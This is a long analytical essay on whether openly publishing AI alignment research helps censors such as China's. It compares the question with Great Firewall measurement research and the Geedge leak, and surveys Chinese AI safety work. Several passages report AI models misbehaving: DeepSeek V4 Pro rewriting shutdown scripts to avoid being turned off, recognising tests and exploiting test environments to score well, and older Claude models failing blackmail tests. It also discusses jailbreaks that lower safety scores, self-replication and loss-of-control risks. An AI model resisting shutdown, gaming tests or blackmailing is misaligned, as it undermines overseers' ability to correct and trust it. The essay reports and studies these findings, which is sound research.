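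Zohaib and colleagues accept that publishing the overloading fault might encourage the operators to fix it. They argue that the operators probably knew about it already and that designers of future internet protocols can learn from it. Their first claim is plausible because the filter's performance fell every day when traffic rose, which its operators could hardly have missed.

### Do the firewall's engineers read research?

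On 11 September 2025 someone leaked about 600 gigabytes of files from Geedge Networks and the MESA Lab, two organisations that help build the firewall. Geedge is a company whose chief scientist is Fang Binxing, and MESA is a lab at the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Information Engineering. Geedge sells its technology to governments in Myanmar, Pakistan, Ethiopia and Kazakhstan, according to *Geedge & MESA Leak* (Wu, 2025).

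The files are fairly good evidence that people at the lab follow academic work. They reportedly include a 2024 progress report on a master's thesis at the institute about recognising traffic from researchers who measure censorship. The student's system looks for patterns typical of three measurement projects, OONI, Censored Planet and GFWatch. It also tries to detect Geneva, a published academic tool that automatically searches for ways past a firewall. The stated aim was to reveal less about the filtering machines to such researchers. The leak does not seem to show whether anyone deployed the system.

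The files also reportedly contain saved copies of a paper on classifying encrypted traffic and a 2008 analysis of UltraSurf, a circumvention tool. Both papers came from Chinese institutions, the first from the Chinese Academy of Sciences itself. Some of the censor's engineers also publish. Zheng Chao of Geedge co-wrote several papers that had been discussed on Net4People, a forum for people who study censorship, according to a post there also titled *Geedge & MESA Leak*.

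The censor reads research and also produces its own. MESA began as a small team in 2012, trained doctoral students and won a national science prize in 2016. Batke and Edelson report in *Service-Level Censorship* that China's internet regulator hired the institute in 2020 to build a system that would measure censorship by posting forbidden material on commercial platforms and testing how they responded. A government with an institute like this can discover many of its firewall's faults without foreign papers. Governments that buy from Geedge may not have one, but they benefit from the Chinese institute's research through the product.

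The leak has since helped censorship researchers. In *Technical Analysis of the Geedge Networks Firewall Source Code Leak* (2026), Ablove, Walker and colleagues describe building and running a copy of Geedge's main product from the leaked code. They found quirks in it that let them identify its use in the Great Firewall. Risky Business reports in *Academics find source code overlaps between Geedge and China's Great Firewall* that the product is one of the firewall's three known filtering systems.

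In *Geedge Cases*, Sheffey, Zohaib and colleagues (2026) extracted almost 7 million web domains from the files and compared them with the two lists that censorship researchers use most. They also tested from several countries whether firewalls blocked the domains. They found that up to 212,000 of the domains blocked in China were on neither list. Outsiders evidently still had large gaps in their knowledge of what China's firewall blocks, despite years of open measurement.

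### From Encore to Wallbleed

The field's best-known ethical dispute was about risks to ordinary people, not about helping censors. In 2015 Sam Burnett and Nick Feamster published Encore, a system for measuring censorship through the browsers of people who visited cooperating websites. A visitor's browser tried to load something from a site that might be blocked and reported whether it arrived, usually without the visitor's knowledge. Critics pointed out that someone in a repressive country could appear to have tried to visit a banned site. Burnett and Feamster later limited the tests to large sites such as Facebook and YouTube, which browsers often contact in the background anyway.

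The SIGCOMM conference accepted the paper but attached a statement that the work was controversial. University review boards, which check research for harm to human subjects, had raised no ethical objection, and the programme committee gave this as a reason for not rejecting the paper outright.

Ten years later, the NDSS conference committee attached a similar statement to *Wallbleed*, but took a stricter view of review boards. The researchers had warned their university that the leaked memory might contain other people's traffic, but the university still exempted the project from full review. The committee said that people were clearly at risk and that the researchers should have challenged the exemption. Fan and colleagues disagreed that this was their duty, but accepted that a board's exemption is not an ethical judgement. They deleted the data before publication.

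In the recent firewall papers, researchers rent their own servers inside China instead of involving volunteers or unwitting users. When they scan other people's computers, they limit the traffic and let owners opt out. They also try to store little personal data, though *Wallbleed* stored much more. They tell tool developers about a weakness before publishing it, and tell the censor only if the weakness endangers users.

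Researchers have not yet agreed on these practices as a standard. The NDSS committee reported that reviewers disagreed about whether the benefits outweighed the risks, and it hoped the dispute would help develop accepted standards. Three researchers, Jackson Sippe, Amir Houmansadr and Eric Wustrow, worked on all three recent papers, so the similarities partly reflect one group's habits. The field seems to approve of their approach to publishing. The QUIC paper won a 2026 award for practical research, according to UMass Amherst's *Manning CICS Researchers Help Reveal Critical Weakness in China's Great Firewall*.

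### How far does the comparison with alignment hold?

Operators who read about a fault in their firewall can repair the fault, and the paper is then of little practical use to them or to anyone trying to get past the firewall. An alignment method such as DPO applies to any language model, so a censor who learns it can use it on every later model, and no one else can prevent this with a repair. A mistaken decision to publish would therefore do more lasting harm in alignment than in censorship research.

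Firewall researchers also choose projects that weaken censorship, so most of their results are worth more to tool builders than to the censor. Alignment researchers mostly want to make models safe and useful, and their methods work as well for a government ministry as for anyone else. Wang and colleagues' 2015 work on recognising random-looking traffic is a closer parallel to an alignment method than *Wallbleed* is, because it described a general technique that a censor could adopt. The firewall later did something similar. This single, ambiguous example is weak evidence, but unlike the more reassuring cases, it suggests that publishing can help censors.

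Telling developers first worked well for firewall research because those who needed the information were few, easy to identify and opposed to the censor. With a new alignment method, the obvious people to tell are the companies that train chatbots, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, which have to censor theirs. Researchers could leave them out, but they would read the paper as soon as it was published, and a few months' head start for Western companies would not protect anybody in China.

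The firewall's slow repairs also don't show that censors make little use of published research. The firewall's operators had to avoid disrupting ordinary internet traffic, and they gained nothing commercially from a better filter. Chinese chatbot companies, by contrast, compete for customers, and the methods that make a model obedient also make it more useful, so the companies have a commercial reason to adopt them. DeepSeek reported using DPO little more than seven months after the DPO paper came out.

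The comparison works much better for research that exposes or removes censorship in models. If someone publishes a prompt that makes a Chinese chatbot discuss the Tiananmen Square killings, the developer can train the next version to resist that prompt, much as a firewall's operators can close a gap. But the developer cannot change copies of open weights that people have already downloaded, so a censor has less power to undo this kind of publication than a firewall's operators, who can repair every machine they control.

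The distinction that Fan and colleagues and Zohaib and colleagues draw also applies directly to alignment research. A researcher who found that a chatbot exposed its users' conversations to strangers should tell the company, even if it censors, because the repair would protect those users. But if the researcher had only found a way to get honest answers out of the model, telling the company first would mainly help it restore the censorship.

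## What has open publication given to AI safety research in China?

Open publication may also make an AI accident in China less likely. Some researchers worry that a future AI system could escape its developers' control, copy itself to other computers and do harm abroad. If that can happen, people outside China have a reason to want Chinese developers to understand safety well, even if the same developers censor their chatbots.

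### The argument from shared danger

Thorbecke, in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), argues that more safety research should be published because rogue AI is a cross-border problem. Publication could also help American and Chinese researchers find common ground without waiting for a treaty.

Some arithmetic shows why a country might want its rivals to have its safety methods. Suppose five Western and five Chinese companies each build a system that could cause a global disaster (all the probabilities here are invented). Each Western company has a good safety method and a 1 per cent chance of causing the disaster. Each Chinese company lacks the method and has a 3 per cent chance. If the accidents are independent, the chance of at least one is

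1 − 0.99^5 × 0.97^5 ≈ 18 per cent

If the Chinese companies adopt the method too, the chance falls to about 10 per cent. If the Western companies keep it secret and make their own systems perfectly safe, the chance is still 14 per cent. But publishing the method helps only if companies use it. If just one of the five Chinese companies does, the chance falls only to about 17 per cent.

The argument depends heavily on how likely such an accident is. Somebody who thinks AI will never escape human control will see little benefit in open publication to weigh against the harm that censorship already does.

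Chinese officials have expressed different views on the risk of losing control of AI. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* describes a report by a state-affiliated think tank that ranked loss of control as a medium-to-low priority, judging it unlikely in the near term. The government later added the risk to its AI Safety Governance Framework, in September 2026. In November the Communist Party's theory journal, Qiushi, warned that AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival, as jacquesthibs reports in *Trump on superintelligence* (2026). Thorbecke thinks Beijing's obsession with control gives it little reason to let autonomous machines operate unchecked.

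China may still not slow down its AI development. Lee (2026) reports in *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* that China's foreign ministry dismissed a proposal for a coordinated slowdown by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as "fearmongering". If neither China nor the United States will slow down, safety methods matter more. Lee also reports that the two governments agreed in September to hold talks on AI risks and set up a channel for communicating about incidents. Officials could use that channel to pass on a warning, but it would do little to help a graduate student in Shanghai who needs a good test for deception.

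### From 15 papers a month to 57

Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that advises on AI safety, counts Chinese technical papers on the safety of the most advanced AI models. In *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024), it counted an average of nearly 15 a month over the previous six months and identified 11 key research groups. According to EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026), the report's July 2026 edition identified 28 key groups and counted 57 papers in April 2026, up from around 36 in June 2025.

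The number of papers therefore rose by more than half in ten months. The comparison is rough because the two later figures are for single months, which can be unusually busy before a conference deadline. The counts also don't measure how good the papers are or how much they draw on foreign work, but they do show that China has a sizeable group of people who could use published safety research.

Twenty of the 28 groups are at universities, and Shanghai AI Lab, a state-backed institute, co-authored roughly one paper in ten. EconoTimes quotes Nick Corvino, who wrote about independent researchers for ChinaTalk, as saying they have "basically no money", though no figures show how much they receive. Foreign nonprofits can fund work in China only through a registered office or a Chinese partner.

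Free papers, test code and open weights probably matter more to Chinese safety researchers than to a company like Alibaba, which can pay engineers to work out a method that hasn't been published. If Western researchers published less, they might therefore hinder Chinese safety research more than they hinder Chinese censorship.

### What Chinese projects took from published work

Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) is the clearest example of borrowing. DeepSeek paid for the assessment, but Concordia designed and ran the tests, and DeepSeek could not change or veto the findings. The tests covered cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, manipulation and loss of control. Concordia also compared the model with its predecessor and with models from Z.ai, Moonshot and OpenAI.

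Concordia mentions two benchmarks whose names American groups made familiar in 2025. Anthropic published Agentic Misalignment, which includes the kind of blackmail test that older Claude models sometimes failed. Palisade Research, a nonprofit, published experiments on shutdown resistance, which check whether a model sabotages a script meant to turn it off. Concordia could have invented its own tests, but shared ones make Chinese and Western models easier to compare.

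In tests without added safeguards, DeepSeek's model rewrote shutdown scripts in 40 per cent of relevant cases to avoid being shut down. With safeguards, it did so in 12 per cent. These figures call for some caution because, on both benchmarks, the model often showed signs of recognising that it was being tested. It may therefore have behaved better than usual or treated the situation as a game. Publication may have contributed to this problem, since descriptions of famous tests end up in the text used to train later models.

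Shanghai AI Lab has studied many of the same safety questions as Western laboratories. In 2025 it assessed about 20 Chinese and Western models, and its findings resembled those of Western researchers, according to Import AI, a newsletter by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. This also helps researchers outside China, because a second group has checked their results.

The lab's later work, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), also tested remedies. One lowered, by up to 62 per cent, a measure of how far manipulation shifts opinions, without making the model less capable. Removing bad examples from the training data made models only slightly more honest. This experiment resembles Western work from 2025 on emergent misalignment, in which training on bad examples in one narrow field makes a model misbehave in others. Developers anywhere can also use the lab's finding that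 reminding AI agents to be safe gave only superficial protection against reward hacking, which means getting a high score by a shortcut instead of doing the task.

DeepSeek has also worked on reward hacking, and Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* newsletter covered the company's measures for agents in October 2026. DeepSeek could draw on Western research, which has discussed the problem since at least 2016. But it would probably have worked on the problem without the safety literature, because customers don't want a programming agent that only pretends to fix their software. In the November assessment, Concordia still found that V4 Pro sometimes searched directly for answers or exploited weaknesses in the test environment.

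Other Chinese researchers study whether AI agents can copy themselves. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* mentions a paper that quantified this risk. Thorbecke describes how a Shanghai safety lab with ties to Fudan University tested five leading open-weight models and found that the basic building blocks of losing human control were already appearing and could be measured. This kind of research needs open weights as well as papers, though Chinese companies now supply many good open models.

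Western users have benefited from Chinese openness too. When Hugging Face investigated a cyberattack, commercial frontier models were little help because details of the attack triggered their safety guardrails. The company instead ran GLM-5.2, an open model from Z.ai, on its own computers, according to ChinaTalk's *china on the hugging face incident*. Running the model themselves let the investigators work without another company's safeguards blocking them.

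The question of what censors would have done without foreign publications applies equally to Chinese safety researchers. They could have devised shutdown tests and thought of self-replication on their own, and their growing output suggests that they depend less on any one Western paper than before. Still, tests invented separately in each country would lack much of the value of a common one.

### What Chinese readers learn from Western essays

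Warnings about AI also reach China through the press. For *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* (2026), Duff, a British diplomat on sabbatical, collected 61 mainland Chinese sources that discussed four Western essays on superintelligent AI. "AI 2027", which imagines a race between America and China, and Amodei's "The Adolescence of Technology" each drew more than 20 articles and probably over a million readers. "Situational Awareness" drew 13 articles and "Superintelligence Strategy" six. All four essays appeared to be freely accessible in China.

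Duff found that 85 per cent of the sources were neutral, meaning they took no position on the essay's content. Duff describes the coverage as serious and sympathetic, and some of it clearly was. One person on the question-and-answer site Zhihu compared humanity to passengers discussing dinner while the front of their car has already gone over a cliff. But a neutral summary doesn't show that its author or its readers agreed with the warning.

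Only 43 per cent of the sources mentioned competition between the United States and China, a central theme of all four essays. The figure was 60 per cent for "AI 2027" and 18 per cent for Amodei's essay. The financial site Wall Street News translated nearly all of Amodei's essay but dropped the paragraph that singled out the Chinese Communist Party as a threat. A headhunting firm replaced the Party's name with "large state entities".

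Duff thinks individual writers and editors probably made most of these cuts, since the originals were available and some sources discussed China openly. Fear of the censors may explain many of the cuts. Editors may also have thought their readers cared more about technology than geopolitics.

Chinese readers could therefore learn a lot about losing control of AI, but much less about how a government could use AI to entrench itself. The first topic matters more to the argument from shared danger. But an author who hopes to persuade Chinese engineers not to build censorship tools can't count on the Chinese press to pass on the message.

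It is harder to say whether these articles influenced anyone who builds or regulates AI. Duff cites research by Matt Sheehan, an expert on Chinese AI policy, which suggests that academics, journalists and company researchers bring foreign debates into Chinese regulation, but did not trace any of the 61 sources to a decision.

Developers may also know the warnings and distrust the people giving them. In *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, Zhang (2026) translates a widely shared blog post by Liu Shengyu, a DeepSeek researcher who does not trust Anthropic or OpenAI to make the best AI cheap and open to everyone. Liu expects AI to match his best work within a year and fears a future where a few companies control most resources. He keeps working anyway because he expects other companies' models to end his career even if he stops.

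### Does the research change what companies release?

China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) summarises a review by the research firm SemiAnalysis of 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. SemiAnalysis found published safety results specific to the model for 31 releases, and only nine of those results were available by launch. It found no safety disclosure at all for 813.

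The 3.6 per cent figure probably makes the companies look more careless than they are. The average of 95 releases per company must include many minor versions, and the companies may have tested models without publishing the results. CAICT, a government-affiliated institute, has run a safety benchmark since April 2024 and works with an industry alliance to get companies to take part, according to the newsletter ChinAI. But outsiders can't check private tests, and these companies have given other safety researchers little in return for the published work they could read.

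Some companies have since published more. Tencent released an 81-page report on its Hy4 model that included independent tests of frontier risks, which Thorbecke calls a first for a major Chinese AI company. Z.ai reviewed the security of GLM 5.3 before releasing its weights in stages, and Moonshot reduced the hacking ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) describes Z.ai as more transparent than its Chinese peers, with some safety research built into its products.

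Published research may have contributed to these changes, but so may customers, regulators and the wish to sell abroad. There is more direct evidence from one company. China Chatbot reports that its developers, who were struggling to stop their AI agent from hacking websites, drew on METR's published work to write their own safety framework. The example comes from a single conversation with a company that wanted to impress its visitors, but it does connect Western safety research with a Chinese product.

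On the same trip, technicians at Moonshot called AI safety research "overrated". They saw little need to study the dangers of superintelligence because they had too little computing power to build it. A few months later the company weakened Kimi's hacking skills, so it evidently took some dangers seriously. Developers who share this view will probably use research on hacking and jailbreaks sooner than research on AI takeover.

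Concordia, which monitors frontier models, reported in May 2026 that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. Chinese researchers had published more and more papers during the preceding year, so publishing more does not by itself reduce the risk of loss of control, which matters most for the argument from shared danger.

The assessment of DeepSeek V4 Pro was more encouraging, since the model was substantially safer than its predecessor. But its safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100 when attackers adapted their jailbreaks to it. Guardrails restored 18 to 47 points, though anyone who downloads the weights can run the model without guardrails. Concordia published its findings on 26 November, and the model's name suggests a version dated 13 August. If so, the assessment was published too late to influence the decision to release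 the model, but DeepSeek can still use it to improve the next one.

### When safety includes censorship

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies signed safety commitments that included testing their models. Some Western experts took this as a sign that Chinese and American developers worry about the same catastrophes, and Clark wrote that "China cares about the same safety risks as us." The China Media Project disagrees. It found that ten of the 17 signatories also had input into the national standard that requires chatbots to follow core socialist values. Two scientists who had co-authored a paper on international AI safety also had input into the standard.

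Sample questions marketed as a supplement to the standard illustrate what "safety" can mean there. One of the bodies behind the standard helped write the questions, which present the defence of human rights as a possible threat to state power and Taiwan's democratisation as an example of "undermining national unity". The China Media Project put the question about Taiwan to GLM-4.5, a model from Z.ai, the company that the Future of Life Institute found more transparent than its Chinese peers. The model replied that there was no such thing as a democratisation process in Taiwan.

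The overlap between the two groups of companies does not prove that the safety commitments were insincere. The country's largest AI companies would probably be in both groups, and they have to follow the content rules whether or not they agree with them. Clark and the China Media Project can also both be right, because a company may want to prevent both cyberattacks and discussion of Taiwan.

Shanghai AI Lab has particularly close ties to the people who write the rules. Its director, Zhou Bowen, chairs a new AI safety group at TC260, the committee behind the content standard, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*. At the group's first meeting, Zhou called for "anticipating frontier risks in advance" and for more international cooperation. His role gives research on loss of control a much better chance of being turned into requirements for Chinese companies. But one of his vice-chairs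 comes from a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police.

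## Could researchers publish work on catastrophic risk and hold back general steering methods?

Safety and censorship overlap in Chinese regulation, but researchers elsewhere could try to separate them when deciding what to publish. They might publish work that mainly prevents catastrophes, such as tests of whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon, and hold back general methods for making a model follow any values its developer chooses. This is a form of differential publication, in which researchers publish, delay or withhold different kinds of work according to expected harm and benefit.

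### The principle behind the proposal

The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed a broader principle, differential technological development, in 2002. He thought people probably could not prevent a technology with large commercial potential, but could influence the order in which technologies arrive. He therefore argued for slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against other technologies.

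Jonas Sandbrink and colleagues restated the principle in a 2022 working paper, *Differential technology development*, which uses low-emission energy as a model. In the 2024 journal version, *Risk-sensitive innovation*, they add that the approach is practical only if someone can foresee what a technology will do and change how soon it arrives. They judge that both are sometimes possible.

Alignment methods are difficult to separate from work on catastrophic risk, because the same paper on preference training can be used for safety or for censorship. They are also difficult to hold back, because researchers can't control when a laboratory in another country has the same idea.

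### Who gains more from a publication?

*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) offers a way to judge whether publishing a piece of research does more to help attackers, who would misuse it, or defenders, who try to prevent the misuse.

Publishing a software flaw usually helps defenders more than attackers, because programmers can often fix the flaw within weeks and send the fix to everyone over the internet. Shevlane and Dafoe warn AI researchers not to assume the same of their own field. For example, criminals have used AI to imitate a chief executive's voice on the telephone, and no software patch can change people's habit of recognising each other by voice. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will help misuse more than defence in a significant fraction of cases.

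The table applies their factors to a new general alignment method, such as DPO before its publication. Here the attacker is a censor, and the defenders are people who expose, remove or evade censorship.

| Factor | Likely answer for a new alignment method |
|---|---|
| Would the censor get it anyway? | Yes, fairly soon, in a country with large laboratories; often not elsewhere |
| Can the censor understand and apply it? | Yes, with some engineers, a base model and political examples |
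| Does protective knowledge convert easily into harmful knowledge? | Yes, by changing the labels or the written policy |
| Would defenders get it anyway? | Companies that retrain models probably would; most dissidents would not |
| Will many people work on a defence? | A few academics and companies |
| Does a good defence exist? | Partly, for open weights; hardly at all for a chatbot on the censor's servers |
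| Can defenders spread it? | Mostly abroad, because the censor controls the services at home |

By these criteria, a general alignment method helps the censor more than it helps the censor's opponents. The size of that advantage depends mainly on the first two rows. Shevlane and Dafoe say that publication makes the most difference to people in a "Goldilocks zone", who are capable enough to use the research but not to discover it themselves.

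Suppose that any state able to invent a method could also apply it. The chance that publication gives the state something new is then

chance that it can apply the method − chance that it would have the method anyway

To illustrate with invented figures, a state with large AI laboratories might have a 99 per cent chance of applying the method if it is published and a 95 per cent chance of having it anyway, so publication would matter in only 4 per cent of cases. For a state with competent engineers but little research, the figures might be 70 and 10 per cent, so publication would matter in 60 per cent of cases. For a state with hardly any engineers, they might be 10 per cent and zero, so it would matter in 10 per cent.

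The zone also depends on what the researcher releases. Shevlane and Dafoe expect a scientific insight to matter most to strong groups already close to it, and code to matter most to weaker groups, since strong ones can reconstruct it from the paper. Withholding a paper's code would therefore barely hinder Alibaba, but it might delay a ministry in a smaller country.

Shevlane and Dafoe argue that researchers should not defend a risky publication, as they often do, by saying that someone else will soon publish the same thing. Researchers should instead ask which decision they would want the whole field to make. But the field now includes DeepSeek and ByteDance, which would have little reason to follow a rule that Western researchers adopted to hinder Chinese censorship.

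Shevlane and Dafoe deliberately leave out most other benefits of publishing, such as scientific progress, and mainly consider intentional misuse. Their factors are therefore not enough to decide whether to publish alignment research, whose main purpose is to prevent accidents. In an appendix, they suggest that the best protection against accidents is often to fix the technology itself. A good alignment method would be such a fix, and withholding it from a censor would also withhold it from everyone else.

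### What could rivals safely share?

Governments face a similar choice when they consider working with a rival on AI safety. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) examines four risks of such cooperation. It could make AI more capable everywhere, help the rival in particular, reveal national secrets, or give the rival a chance to do harm, for example by hiding a backdoor in shared software.

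Verification and agreed practice seem most suitable to them. Verification means procedures for confirming a claim about an AI system, such as how much computing power a company used to train it. Agreed practice includes safety frameworks and common rules for reporting accidents. They are more cautious about shared infrastructure, which people can use for many purposes, and about evaluations. Testers have to bring out a model's full ability to find out how dangerous it is, and a rival could use the same techniques to make its own models perform better.

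A censor would gain little from the two areas Bucknall and colleagues favour. For example, knowing how to confirm the number of chips in a data centre does not help anyone make a chatbot deny a massacre. Researchers could therefore publish this work under almost any version of the proposal. However, this research would not make an AI system behave well. Bucknall and colleagues do not include training methods among their four areas, though they cite RLHF as an example of safety research that also makes models more capable.

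The United States has shared safety technology with a rival before. In the early 1960s it gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, which prevent unauthorised nuclear detonations. Bucknall and colleagues, drawing on research by Jeffrey Ding, explain that both countries clearly benefited from preventing an accidental war, and that the early devices were simple enough to describe without revealing weapons secrets.

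Such a device also gives a government firmer control over its own officers, as an alignment method gives a developer firmer control over a model, but the government cannot use the device to stop citizens reading about a massacre. American officials could therefore share the designs without strengthening Soviet censorship. Alignment researchers usually find it harder to share safety methods without also helping censors.

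*Private Capabilities, Public Alignment*, a 2026 post on the discussion site LessWrong, proposes almost the opposite division. It calls on states to publish their alignment code, training procedures and tests while keeping secret the research that makes AI more powerful. Rivals would then be less likely to lose control of their systems, and the publishing country would supposedly keep almost all of its lead.

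ChatGPT owed much of its success to RLHF, an alignment method, so the post's claim that alignment methods don't help anyone win wars or build better products is hard to believe. The post does concede that RLHF improves both safety and capability, and suggests leaving out the details that matter for capability, even if this makes the work harder to reproduce.

One of the post's aims is to prevent AI-enabled authoritarianism, and its argument has a larger gap here. It points out that dictators have always depended on workers, on enforcers with families and moral limits, and on more informants than they could trust. AI could replace all of them. But a dictator could rely on AI enforcers only if they obeyed, and alignment methods are what would make them obey. The post does not address the possibility that publishing these methods could help dictators get that obedience.

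A related debate concerns interpretability, the study of how models work internally. In *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research*, Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan recommend publishing work widely unless it could greatly increase AI's capabilities, in which case researchers should first show it to a few trusted people. One commenter thought publication was plainly good because far fewer people work on interpretability than on making AI more powerful. Another replied that "it's all one tech tree", because anyone who understands a network well enough to align it can probably improve it too. On this view, researchers may not learn for years whether an insight helps more with alignment or with capabilities.

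That objection is even harder to answer when the worry is censorship. Safety teams and censors both want trained behaviour to persist in conversations they didn't anticipate, so an insight that helps one usually helps the other.

### Six kinds of research

The proposal is easier to judge when applied to actual safety research. The ratings below are rough judgements about new publications, not methods that everyone already has.

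| Research | Value against catastrophe | Use to a censor | Can researchers separate the two? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests for dangerous capabilities | High | Low | Yes |
| Removing weapons knowledge | Fairly high | Moderate | Hardly |
| Interpretability | Uncertain, possibly high | Low to moderate | Partly |
| Preference training | Moderate | Moderate | No |
| Training on written principles | Possibly high | Possibly high | No |
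| Classifiers | Fairly high | Moderate | Hardly |

Tests for dangerous capabilities are the easiest work to separate from general steering methods. A laboratory that reports whether its model can guide a novice through growing a pathogen tells a censor almost nothing about controlling political answers. These tests still require care because, as Bucknall and colleagues point out, the questions may contain sensitive information, and a good measure of a dangerous ability can guide someone trying to create it. A laboratory can deal with this by publishing the results and general procedure but keeping the most sensitive questions private.

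Removing weapons knowledge is a less clear case. Developers can filter documents about pathogens out of the pre-training text, or train a finished model to lose the knowledge, which researchers call unlearning. Both methods start from a description of what the model should not know, and a censor could list the events of June 1989 there instead of virology. If this worked, it would do more lasting damage than a trained refusal, because steering could not reverse it.

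Political facts would probably be harder to remove, though. Dangerous technical knowledge appears mostly in specialised papers, while accounts of a famous massacre turn up in news, memoirs and casual conversation in many languages.

Interpretability researchers can sometimes publish how to detect something in a model without publishing how to change it. A method that reveals whether a model is hiding facts helps safety researchers and people who study censorship. But once researchers have found the pattern inside a model that accompanies refusals, a censor can strengthen it. A government that can order a developer to retrain its model has little need to do this.

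Even a method that only detects something can help people avoid detection. Shevlane and Dafoe describe Grover, a model that researchers at the University of Washington built to write fake news so that they could learn to recognise it. When the researchers used their detector to filter out the articles it recognised, the remaining articles were harder to detect. A company could similarly use a published test for political slant to keep only the slanted answers that the test misses. Researchers might therefore hold back some of their test questions, which would hinder other scientists much less than hiding the whole method.

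The proposal works worst for training methods. Preference training helps prevent catastrophe by making a model do what its developer wants, which is also why a censor would use it. The basic methods are already public, so researchers could withhold only improvements. The problem is more serious for training on written principles, because the best new work, such as *Teaching Claude Why*, aims to make good behaviour carry over to unfamiliar situations, and propagandists want the same for the behaviour they train.

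A company could try to publish only the part of its work that concerns catastrophes, such as a set of model answers about biological weapons. This would give a censor no political content and little technical help. Other developers could use the answers to make their own models refuse requests about these weapons, but not to make an AI agent honest or stop it from resisting shutdown. They also could not check whether the company's general method worked.

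Methods for training safety classifiers are also easy to reuse for censorship. A developer can write rules about which weapons questions to block, have a language model generate examples of allowed and forbidden conversations, and train a classifier on them. The same steps produce a political filter if the rules cover political speech instead. Large Chinese companies already have filters and might gain only a faster or more precise one, while a state without experience building them could gain more.

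Research that measures a model's behavior is fairly easy to separate from research that changes it, and researchers can publish most of the first kind without helping a censor much. But a developer who learns from a published test that a model is dangerous still needs a way to make it safer, and the proposal would hold back many of the best methods.

### Why secrecy would be hard to maintain

Customers pay for models that follow instructions, so a company that finds a better way to control its models will build it into its products whether or not it publishes a paper. If the company releases a model's weights, anyone who downloads them benefits from the method, and if it sells fine-tuning, customers can train the model to follow their own values. To keep a censor from benefiting, the company would have to restrict the product as well as the paper.

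Other laboratories would also rediscover many withheld methods, as DeepSeek did after OpenAI kept the training of o1 secret. Shevlane and Dafoe partly answer this by arguing that researchers should consider everyone who might misuse the work, not just the most capable states. Secrecy could hinder a state with few researchers, but only until a Chinese company published an equivalent method.

Secrecy would also make it harder for outsiders to check on the companies. Shevlane and Dafoe note that open research gives people some idea of what laboratories are doing, which they need to hold the laboratories accountable. This is especially important for political control, because companies and their owners can misuse alignment methods too. If only three or four American companies knew the most effective ways to shape a model's opinions, a government that wanted to use those methods would only have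 to pressure those companies.

Researchers might object. *Private Capabilities, Public Alignment* quotes Helen Toner, an AI policy expert, who expected that US government restrictions on publishing would prompt a significant number of researchers to work elsewhere. Interpretability tools would also improve more slowly if only a few trusted people could use them. A commenter on Hobbhahn and Chan's post quoted an argument that these tools, like other technology, become good through use, as thousands of people complain about them and make small improvements.

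### GPT-2 in 2019

AI companies have withheld research before because they feared misuse. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that wrote unusually convincing text, but did not immediately release the parameters of the larger versions because it worried that people would use them to mass-produce fake reviews, comments and news. It released the model in stages and called this an experiment in responsible disclosure, a term from computer security.

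Two master's students at Brown University soon built and released their own version of GPT-2. According to Shevlane and Dafoe, the students wanted to show that a malicious person could easily do the same, and that releasing only part of the work was therefore futile. Their success is good evidence that withholding parameters does not stop skilled people for long. But OpenAI had already described how the model worked, so the students did not show how long developing GPT-2 would have taken without that description.

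Some critics said that GPT-2 was no use for disinformation because its text was hard to direct. By the time Shevlane and Dafoe wrote, other researchers had begun to solve that problem with models that took a headline and other details as instructions. Shevlane and Dafoe conclude that researchers should judge a paper by the whole family of methods likely to follow from it. By that standard, a new alignment method could eventually be useful to a censor even if it has weaknesses today, such as behaviour that fails in unfamiliar conversations.

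### The cryptographic findings of 2026

In the second half of 2026, Anthropic made several different decisions about publishing cryptographic research. In July it published two attacks Claude had found, one on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and one on a weakened form of AES, a widely used cipher. According to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), neither attack affected any system in use.

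Birch (2026) reports in *AI and Crypto, Friends and Foes* that the attack on HAWK cut the work needed to break the smallest test version from about 2^64 operations to 2^38, a 67-million-fold reduction. HAWK's designers confirmed the finding and withdrew the scheme from the US standards selection process. Publication therefore helped the defenders, who learned about the weakness before anyone depended on HAWK.

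On 30 November Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography, the mathematics behind some newer encryption standards. One described a possible but far from practical attack by a future quantum computer, and the other three supported the security of these systems. *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin, 2026) reports that rumours had already been spreading for two weeks, including false claims that someone had broken RSA, a common encryption method.

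The companies treated another set of findings differently. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) said that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies told the US government first and are not publishing their methods or saying exactly when they made the discoveries. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*, quotes a senior official at Britain's cybersecurity agency, who confirmed that the discovery was new and valid but saw no immediate threat.

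Within five months, Anthropic published attacks that were either far from practical or affected no system in use, and withheld the details of weaknesses in cryptography that people rely on. This differential publication was fairly easy because cryptographers know which algorithms are in use and can estimate how much computing an attack needs. It is harder to tell whether a ministry will one day use a training method.

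Defenders also lose little from this secrecy. Newer encryption standards already exist and rely on different mathematics, so a bank can switch to them without knowing how the attack works. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to switch their systems in the first half of 2027. Once enough others have switched, publishing the methods should be much less dangerous.

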